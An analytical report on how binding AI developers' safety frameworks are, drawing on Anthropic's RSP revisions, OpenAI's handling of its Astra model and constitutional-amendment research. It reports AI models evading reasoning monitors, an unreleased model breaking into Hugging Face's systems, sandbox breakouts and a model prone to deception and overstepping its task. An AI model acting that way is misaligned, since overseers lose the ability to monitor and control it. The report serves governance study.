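# How binding AI safety commitments should be when knowledge about the risks changes quickly

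## What are AI safety commitments, and what makes one rigid?

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A developer usually publishes these promises in one policy, called a safety framework, which explains how the developer will assess the risks and what it will do about them, including when it will hold a model back. Developers write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. How hard they are to rewrite matters because models now gain dangerous abilities within months and evidence about the dangers arrives unevenly.

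Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. After governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the number of developers with a framework grew to twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve between 8% and 34% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

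Promises within one framework can differ a lot in strength. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The company also keeps a roadmap of safety goals, but promises only to grade its own progress on them in public. This report calls both of these commitments, because it uses the word for anything from "must" to "may".

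### From a threshold to a decision

Under a typical commitment, a developer whose model can do a certain dangerous thing must have certain protections in place before going further. The level of dangerous ability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold. The developer runs evaluations (tests of what the model can do) to find out whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, some named person or body decides whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's first framework had this form, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company matched levels of capability with required protections and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

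OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks, which the company recently had to apply, is a current example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of danger. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

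Evaluation starts with automated tests. OpenAI sets in advance which scores suggest that a threshold may be near. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's top leadership. The group weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, and can ask for deeper tests before recommending whether the safeguards suffice. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

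On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than the company's previous model and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host machine, and gained full control of a hardened operating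 system from an ordinary user's account.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had crossed the threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. As part of the evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers at first. It released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

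*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August. But it is hard to tell how much of the delay the rule caused. The two-week pause in training came after another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives both events as the background to the company's changes, which include a plan to rewrite the framework itself.

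The wording also left OpenAI plenty of room. It didn't specify how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI resolved that doubt against itself, based on published evidence that mostly concerned browsers and an operating system. The "halt" lasts only until OpenAI itself specifies a Critical standard. The 2025 text listed security controls for High models only. In August 2026, OpenAI defined stricter controls and continued the parts of Astra's development that met them. That may have satisfied the clause, but the framework has no test that an outsider could use to decide.

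OpenAI uses the same process to change the threshold as to apply it. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can step in afterwards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic's process is formally stricter, but changes passed through it four times between April and July 2026.

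### Where rigidity comes from

Rigidity is how difficult or damaging it is for the developer to depart from a commitment or change it, whatever the cause. A developer that wants out of a commitment can reinterpret the wording, amend it, invoke an exception, or break the commitment, and a different constraint applies to each.

Precise wording guards against reinterpretation, because a vague promise, such as to do what is "appropriate", is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that none scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

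How hard a commitment is to amend depends on whose agreement the developer needs, how long the process takes, and whether the developer must publish and explain the change. A commitment that one person can change in an afternoon is flexible in this respect, even if its wording is precise.

Escape clauses are provisions that suspend or lower a commitment in stated circumstances. OpenAI has one that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit OpenAI's use of the clause, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

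Finally, a commitment's rigidity depends on the penalty for openly breaking it. The developer's reputation may suffer if staff, customers or the press notice and care. If the developer has written the commitment into an agreement with a customer or an investor, that party could sue. The law may also penalize a breach. California's SB-53, for example, provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

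A developer looking for a way out of a commitment will take the cheapest one, so these costs do not simply add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that reinterpreting a promise would cost a company $50 million in lost trust, invoking the escape clause $30 million, and open breach $80 million, but amending the promise would cost only $1 million in staff time. The promise then binds the company only when escaping it would gain less than $1 million. Doubling the penalty for breach would not make the promise more binding, because the company would amend it instead. This example is simplified, because in practice the costs depend on each other. An amendment in the week of a release may provoke the same outcry as a breach, and vague wording weakens every penalty because nobody can prove a breach.

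A commitment can be strict in its wording but easy to amend, or the reverse. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that solves more than 12 of 20 listed hacking tasks until outside testers have spent 30 days attacking its safeguards. The wording leaves no room for dispute, but the chief executive alone can amend the document with immediate effect. If a new model solves 15 tasks, the chief executive can raise the limit to 16 overnight, and the company can release the model without breaking its promise. A second developer promises "appropriate precautions" before any dangerous release and requires the consent of nine out of ten directors to change that sentence. The sentence could remain unchanged for a decade without ever stopping a release, because it doesn't specify which precautions are appropriate.

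OpenAI provides a real example that is nearly as clean. Besides the Preparedness Framework, it maintains a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The top tier for cyberattacks in this second document repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, so the two are equally precise, but they differ in the other sources of rigidity. Material changes to the legal document go before a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and the company must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI also designates this document as its framework under the Californian law, so the fines presumably apply to it. However, the duty to halt development, OpenAI's most demanding promise, appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which is easier to amend because the chief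 executive can change it on a recommendation.

### Two ways to go wrong

Loosening a commitment means changing it to permit more, and tightening it means changing it to permit less. More rigidity is not always better, but a commitment can also be too easy to loosen. It usually starts to hold a company back when a valuable model is ready and a competitor is close behind, and the company that would gain from loosening it also decides whether to do so. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments over time without clear justification.

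A commitment can also be so hard to change that it keeps requiring what new evidence shows to be useless or even harmful. Anthropic's first framework, for example, called for evaluations every three months, but the company later changed this to every six because the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing (Anthropic, 2026). The stakes would be higher if a framework forced a careful developer to stop while careless ones continued. Anthropic argues that this could leave the world less safe because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it comes from a company with a commercial interest in not stopping, and Anthropic itself wrote that the situation had not yet arisen.

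The choice is difficult because a developer can make the same change for good or bad reasons. When it raises a threshold, it may have learned that the old one flagged harmless models, or it may want to release a model. The developer holds most of the evidence, and Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applied without a record of changes and the reasons for them. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

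The two errors are not fully symmetric, because a developer can nearly always do more than it has promised without amending the commitment. When OpenAI suspected that Astra had Critical ability, for example, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools, which required no amendment. Making a commitment hard to amend therefore seldom prevents caution and mostly makes the commitment harder to loosen. The exception is a rule that uses up time or staff needed for better precautions, as the three-month interval did.

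Economists study problems like this one in constitutional economics, which examines how people choose the rules under which they will later make decisions. These rules might set how many votes a decision needs or which decisions are ruled out altogether. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did much to found the field with *The Calculus of Consent* in 1962. Ordinary economics, by contrast, studies what people do within existing rules. Card players can agree on fair rules more easily before the deal than after it, because nobody yet knows whose hand each rule will favour. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, since a company writes its framework alone and many of the people at risk have no say in it. But the difference in timing still applies. A company that decides well before a release who may change a threshold does not yet know which model will reach it or what a delay will cost,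 whereas it knows both in the week of the release.

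## What happened when safety frameworks met evidence their authors had not expected?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each found that their safety frameworks no longer fit the facts. Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise before it became burdensome to keep. OpenAI did not revise its framework until a model reached the highest threshold, then worked out much of its response over the next four weeks.

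### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models did little besides chat. The company was writing about dangers that no model yet posed, so it made its commitments conditional, promising to pause if the required safeguards were not ready in time. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely open because it did not yet know what models several generations away would need.

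Anthropic has since explained that it expected staff to build safeguards sooner if they were required for a launch. It also thought that other developers might copy the policy, and that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence might persuade other companies and governments to act too. This last hope mattered most for the pause, because Anthropic suspected from the start that it could not reach the highest levels alone, since they might involve stopping a hostile state from misusing its models. It was counting on governments to help by the time it got to those levels.

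Parts of Anthropic's safety framework worked. In May 2025 the company put its ASL-3 safeguards into force, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, and built classifiers that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. It found the cost reasonable. When Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

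The thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework turned out to be much vaguer than the company had thought. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are released before the studies finish. A company in this position can take precautions with its own models, but it has a weak case for telling everyone else to do the same.

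Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the higher safety levels began to look unreachable. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard, SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If ASL-4 or ASL-5 had required anything similar, Anthropic's promise to pause could have obliged it to stay paused until governments helped.

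Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy on February 24, 2026, and withdrew its promise to stop even if other companies did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* attributes the withdrawal to the company's argument against stopping while careless rivals continue. The new policy separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to pursue whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. A shortfall against the required safeguards was a reason to pause under the old policy. Anthropic now has to describe any gap between its own measures and its industry recommendations in its regular risk reports.

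It also added the roadmap of public goals. One goal is for Anthropic to find a way of attacking its own systems that works better than the efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or AI. Anthropic must also show some risk reports, nearly complete, to outside experts it appoints, but this requirement applied to none of its models when version 3.0 came out. The four further amendments between April and July 2026 kept the reports and the roadmap, on which Anthropic grades its own progress.

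### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy. Deleting the promise was the better of the two choices, because outsiders can see a deletion but may not notice for years that a company has weakened a promise by redefining its terms.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and publicly defended the revision, argues that the old policy gave the people assessing a model a reason to conclude that it fell short of a threshold, because declaring the threshold crossed could trigger requirements that the company had no way to meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company puts the harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected at $1 billion. Declaring a crossing is worthwhile above a 10% chance that it is real if the declaration leads to safeguards costing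 $100 million, but only above 90% if it leads to a pause costing $900 million. The harsher consequence makes the company much slower to admit that a model has reached the same threshold, and if the evidence usually stays as ambiguous as it did in biology, the company may never be 90% sure.

I think this is the best argument for version 3.0, but it doesn't get all the way there.

It supports a milder consequence, or an assessor who does not stand to lose from the answer, but does not by itself support having no consequence.

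Karnofsky also presents the change as ordinary iteration. He argues that people should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically, and says he would never have agreed to a first version that could change only in its details. His earlier writing on conditional promises treated them mainly as a route to regulation, and allowed for escape clauses in case less careful developers pulled ahead. Political support for slowing AI has since fallen well short of what he hoped for.

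Other people had taken the promise literally. One critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Others objected that people had made career decisions because of it. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned, not to drop the rule requiring a pause if safeguards were missing. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

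The objection is stronger than the lack of documented cases suggests. A public promise is useful because staff, rivals and officials can act on it without asking for a contract. If they later have to prove that they relied on it, they will trust the next one less. If Anthropic had always meant the pause to depend on what other developers did, it could have said so prominently in 2023, and nobody would have relied on more than that.

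Some critics go further and argue that the pause was never a commitment, because Anthropic's leaders could change the policy whenever they stopped agreeing with it. The ASL-3 episode counts against this, because Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply with its own standard. The policy therefore did affect what the company did while the burden of complying was manageable. But nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep the promise once the expected burden grew.

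GovAI gave version 3.0 a mixed review, which seems right. Anthropic now has to tell the public more about its risks, including where its protections fall short of what it thinks the industry needs. In exchange, it gave up the one provision under which a shortfall would have stopped it. Its reasons also rested partly on a political forecast, which can go out of date as quickly as evidence about models. By August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), all the frontier companies were talking about "pacing" and had joined in a letter called Pacing the Frontier.

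### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI has two duties when a model is Critical. It must "halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard, and its safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Writing a standard would end the halt but would not satisfy the second duty, which requires protections that work. The need for additional safeguards also applies to models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical.

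In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far. It published no such update in the sixteen months before Astra's test results, so the published text still had no Critical standard when the company needed one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, had already complained that the sections on safeguards generally did not state a level of assurance, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

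| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Duty under the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face | No Critical duty, since OpenAI had rated no model Critical |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Additional safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical |
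| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and undertook to revise the framework | As on August 7 |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run | As on August 7 |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | A halt until a Critical standard exists, and sufficient safeguards during development |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra | Sufficient safeguards before release |

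Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the August 7 slowdown as required by the framework. That is a fair reading, although the framework's wording is less clear than this suggests. Its requirement to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had found only that it could not rule this out. The partial pause fits the weaker requirement to add safeguards for a model that may be approaching that threshold.

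By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, it considered its safeguards good enough, so no full halt followed. It had listed individual security controls in August, but it explained most clearly in the September announcement that a Critical model needs protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Outsiders therefore learned the standard at about the same time as they learned that Astra had met it. OpenAI may well have settled the standard internally some weeks earlier, but nobody outside could check whether it had adjusted the standard to fit the model.

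The two-week pause is weaker evidence for the framework than it first appears. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI first mentioned the pause alongside both the break-in and the Astra finding, but its September account tied the pause to the break-in, which did not involve Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities. A threshold is little help when a developer has misjudged what a model can do, and OpenAI learned of its mistake only through an accident.

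On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, which was then a suspected Critical model. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical. The company says it had put new safety and security requirements in place before the restart. If those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, the restart was consistent with the framework. Otherwise, the duty to halt should have applied as soon as OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and the company has not published that date.

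OpenAI deserves credit for the rating, because a reluctant developer could have used results from Irregular, an outside security company, to argue for a lower one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of tasks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier. The Critical threshold is about hardened targets, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' assessments, in which Astra built a working exploit against a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

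This is compatible with Karnofsky's point about incentives, though it seems to contradict it. OpenAI could declare the threshold crossed without committing itself to a long stop, because it controlled what would count as a Critical standard. If the declaration had triggered a halt that only an outside body could lift, OpenAI might have found Irregular's results more persuasive. This is speculation, since the company has not described how it weighed the consequences.

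The framework was also unclear about how to treat the finding that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. For a High or Critical model, OpenAI must show that its safeguards are sufficient despite any ability and tendency to undermine them that testers discover. OpenAI said that the evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. So Astra had shown the ability but, on OpenAI's account, little of the tendency. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The full report on the safeguards is internal, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's argument depended on the monitors.

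The framework had a real but limited influence. Because of it, OpenAI was testing for this ability, had agreed in advance that the result would be serious, and had a procedure for deciding what to do. OpenAI had also used it in June 2025 to prepare for models approaching the High threshold in biology. But the framework did not specify how much work to stop, for how long, or which protections would be enough. OpenAI made those decisions in August, under pressure from an accident that the Critical threshold had not caught.

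The planned revision follows from that accident. The 2025 framework mainly covers decisions to deploy a model, although it allows for checks during development. The break-in happened during testing, and OpenAI now wants a framework that covers training as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for this. On November 18 it described its current practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it appears not to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December. The legal compliance document from May is not a replacement, since OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" when it introduced that document.

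### Restraint that no threshold required

Developers have also held back models when no threshold required it. In late September OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). None of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework concerns deception, though OpenAI would have had to consider it when judging the safeguards of a Critical model. Jackson welcomes the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

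Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is a clearer case. In August the company had told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and committed, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones.

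Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a major training run. This weakens the claim that a company will slow down only if it has bound itself in advance. But binding rules matter most when a company would rather continue, and a voluntary delay is a poor test of that case. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

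The two companies' histories show that a developer can delete the central promise of its framework without outside consent, and that a written threshold can lead to a public warning and a partial stop within a day. They cannot show what either company would have done without its framework. OpenAI was already tightening its controls after the break-in when the Astra results arrived, so it might have paused much of the same work anyway. Neither history includes the hardest test, in which a model crosses a threshold, the safeguards are plainly inadequate and a rival is about to release something similar.

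The evidence is also selective, because most of it comes from the companies themselves. They announce the models they decide are dangerous, but when a company decides that a borderline model falls just short of dangerous, outsiders may see only an ordinary release. Those are the cases where it would be hardest to detect whether the company's interests had influenced its decision.

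## Can the rigidity of a commitment be measured?

The histories of two companies can't show how firmly safety frameworks bind in general. Comparing developers would require a way to score rigidity, which political scientists have tried for decades to build for national constitutions. They define constitutional rigidity as the difficulty of the formal amendment procedure, so their scores cover only one of the ways a developer can get out of a commitment.

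### How an amendment procedure becomes a number

In 1994 Donald Lutz scored 82 constitutions for rigidity, from the 50 American states and 32 countries. In 1999 Arend Lijphart sorted countries into four groups by the majority needed to pass an amendment. Both looked mainly at the size of the required vote, while other researchers looked at who had to agree. In 2005 Astrid Lorenz tried and failed to apply Lutz's index to new countries, and proposed a measure that combined the type of majority with the number of bodies or actors that vote.

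Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, reviews attempts to measure constitutional rigidity and offers an index of 94 democracies that can be calculated by hand. The index adds up the share of votes that an amendment must win in each elected body. In Greece, two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, with an election in between. The amendment needs a three-fifths majority in one and a simple majority in the other, so Greece scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. Tsebelis then adds 0.01 for each minor rule that makes amendment harder and subtracts 0.01 for each that makes it easier. Greece gains 0.01 because the first parliament must vote twice and loses 0.01 because the constitution offers an alternative procedure, so its score stays at 1.10.

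Germany requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers of its legislature to amend its constitution. If each party held the same share of seats in both chambers, the second chamber would be no extra obstacle, and Tsebelis would count the two as one. He therefore measures the distance between the chambers by taking the difference in each party's share, squaring these differences, adding them up and taking the square root. For Germany the distance is 0.281. He multiplies two-thirds by 1 plus this distance, which gives about 0.854, then adds 0.01 because the rule requires two-thirds of all members, not just of those present. Germany's final score is 0.864.

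Greece therefore scores as clearly more rigid than Germany. An older scheme by Rafael La Porta and colleagues ranks them in the opposite order. It gives one point each if an amendment needs a majority of the legislature, the approval of the head of state or a referendum. It gives another point for each of several further hurdles, including a majority above 66%, the consent of both chambers, and approval by two successive legislatures. Under the procedures described above, Germany earns three points and Greece two. The schemes disagree because La Porta's gives no extra point for a three-fifths majority, while Tsebelis treats a vote after an election as a second obstacle almost as large as the first.

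This kind of disagreement is common. When Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared the existing indices, only three pairs correlated above 0.5, and one pair correlated negatively.

### Do stricter rules lead to fewer amendments?

If an index measures how hard a constitution is to amend, countries with high scores should amend less often, other things being equal. Ginsburg and Melton tested this in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), using up to 790 past and present constitutions. The features of the formal procedure never had a statistically significant effect on the amendment rate, and the estimated effects were often not in the expected direction. Ginsburg and Melton proposed that "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, matters more. They had no direct data on attitudes, so they used the rate at which the country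 had amended its previous constitution as a proxy.

This substitute for measuring culture may partly measure old procedures, as the United States shows. Americans never amended their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, so on this measure their amendment culture is "fossilized", as *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* puts it. But the Articles required every state legislature to agree to an amendment, and that rule may explain the lack of amendments as much as any attitude does.

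Tsebelis makes a related statistical objection. Ginsburg and Melton's regression includes a country's past amendment rate, which is largely an earlier value of what they wanted to explain. Including it exaggerates the importance of the past rate and hides the effect of the amendment rules. He also objects that their sample includes dictatorships, where the amendment rule has little effect because rulers can ignore the constitution.

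His own test covers countries only in the years when they were democracies. A country one standard deviation more rigid amended its constitution about a third of a standard deviation less often, a result that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0003). The average democracy amended its constitution in about one year out of four. Requiring a referendum adds 0.5 to a country's rigidity score, nearly two standard deviations, so a major new hurdle has a substantial effect. But since rigidity is the only predictor in this regression, a coefficient of a third means that it accounts for only about 11% of the variation in amendment frequency between countries.

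Tsebelis has a good explanation for the weak fit between rigidity and amendment rates. A strict procedure prevents amendments, but politicians who are content with their constitution will leave it alone even if the procedure is lax. Countries with rigid constitutions should therefore all have low amendment rates, while those with flexible ones should have anything from low to high, and the data fit this pattern. The relationship also became clearer when Tsebelis left out amendments that experts had rated as minor, with one to six experts per country.

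The reply shows that amendment rules matter in democracies, but culture could still matter a great deal. In *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, Tarabar and Young (2019) measured national culture with survey-based indices instead of past amendment rates. They found that more individualistic and long-term-oriented societies amend their constitutions more often, and that societies averse to uncertainty amend them less.

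### Flexibility and survival

People may replace a constitution that they cannot amend. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions generally lasted longer when they were easier to amend, but that the risk of replacement rose again among those that were very easy to amend.

Their measure of flexibility relied partly on how often countries had amended their constitutions, which mixes the rule with its supposed effect. Contiades and Fotiadou, in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, saw the later work on amendment culture as a correction of this flaw. Tsebelis also doubts the reversal, which appears in the middle of the range as well as at the extreme. He suspects that it comes from authoritarian countries. Of the constitutions in his sample that are more than a century old, he names six with low rigidity scores, including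 Norway's and the Netherlands', and three with high scores, including the American one. This is only suggestive, because his sample covers constitutions in force in 2013 and leaves out those that had already failed.

The finding may apply only partly to safety frameworks. Replacing a constitution usually takes a convention or a revolution, so a state has a reason to amend its existing one. At a company, the same people who would approve a small amendment to the framework can also withdraw or rewrite it. Making amendments harder would therefore achieve little unless the stricter rule also covered replacing the whole document.

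### What developers changed, and what they disclosed

*Silent Revision* (2026), by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most detailed record of how frameworks change. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and anything the developers had published about their revisions. Seven developers had at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, looking for each old commitment in the new text and then for new ones.

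A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, the strength of the obligation, what the developer would disclose, or what had to follow. For example, replacing "will" with "may" was material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength was not. Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the developer's account would know that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. An account earned only partial credit if it named a general class of commitments without giving the direction of the change.

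| Revision | Form of the developer's account | Loosened, removed or moved elsewhere | Tightened | Added | Material changes not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
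| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account to check |

Developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 cases, or 75% of the material changes to existing commitments. Zhu included changes that loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another, but without these mixed cases the share is still 70%. Developers also added 173 new commitments. When these are included, the 230 cases make up just under half of all material changes.

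Where a developer had published an account of its changes, the account omitted 30% of the material changes and referred only vaguely to another 34%. OpenAI's list of twelve changes, for example, omitted a new footnote under which a model derived from one below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but the revision removed a number from one of them.

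Weakenings were not fully identified in 70% of cases, compared with 52% for strengthenings. A weakening that nobody notices does little damage to a company's reputation, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write these accounts may be more eager to describe the new measures they have worked on.

The evidence for this difference is moderately strong. Zhu's significance test (p = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although all the changes in one revision share the same drafters and announcement. But the difference appears in seven of the eight revisions with an account. If both directions were equally likely, at least seven out of eight would show it by chance about 3.5% of the time.

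The coding is a bigger concern. A Claude model made the first pass using written rules that Zhu had designed, and Zhu, who also held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty, and their codes closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and which way they went. The match was much weaker on how fully developers had announced the changes, with scores of 0.59 and 0.60 on a measure where researchers usually want at least 0.667. Most of these disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% one, which also falls to 49% if one counts document sections instead of single commitments.

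The pooled figures also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu checked one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all visible in the markup. Anthropic's written summaries of that revision did not fully identify two of the five.

Counting changes also ignores how much each one matters. Losing Anthropic's promise to pause and losing one item from a list both count as a weakening. Tsebelis faced the same problem with constitutional amendments and asked experts to rate their significance. Nobody seems to have done this yet for safety frameworks.

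### What the scored assessments measure

Other assessments grade what a framework contains. One is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered for NPR's audience in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to June 3. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had no published framework and scored lower still.

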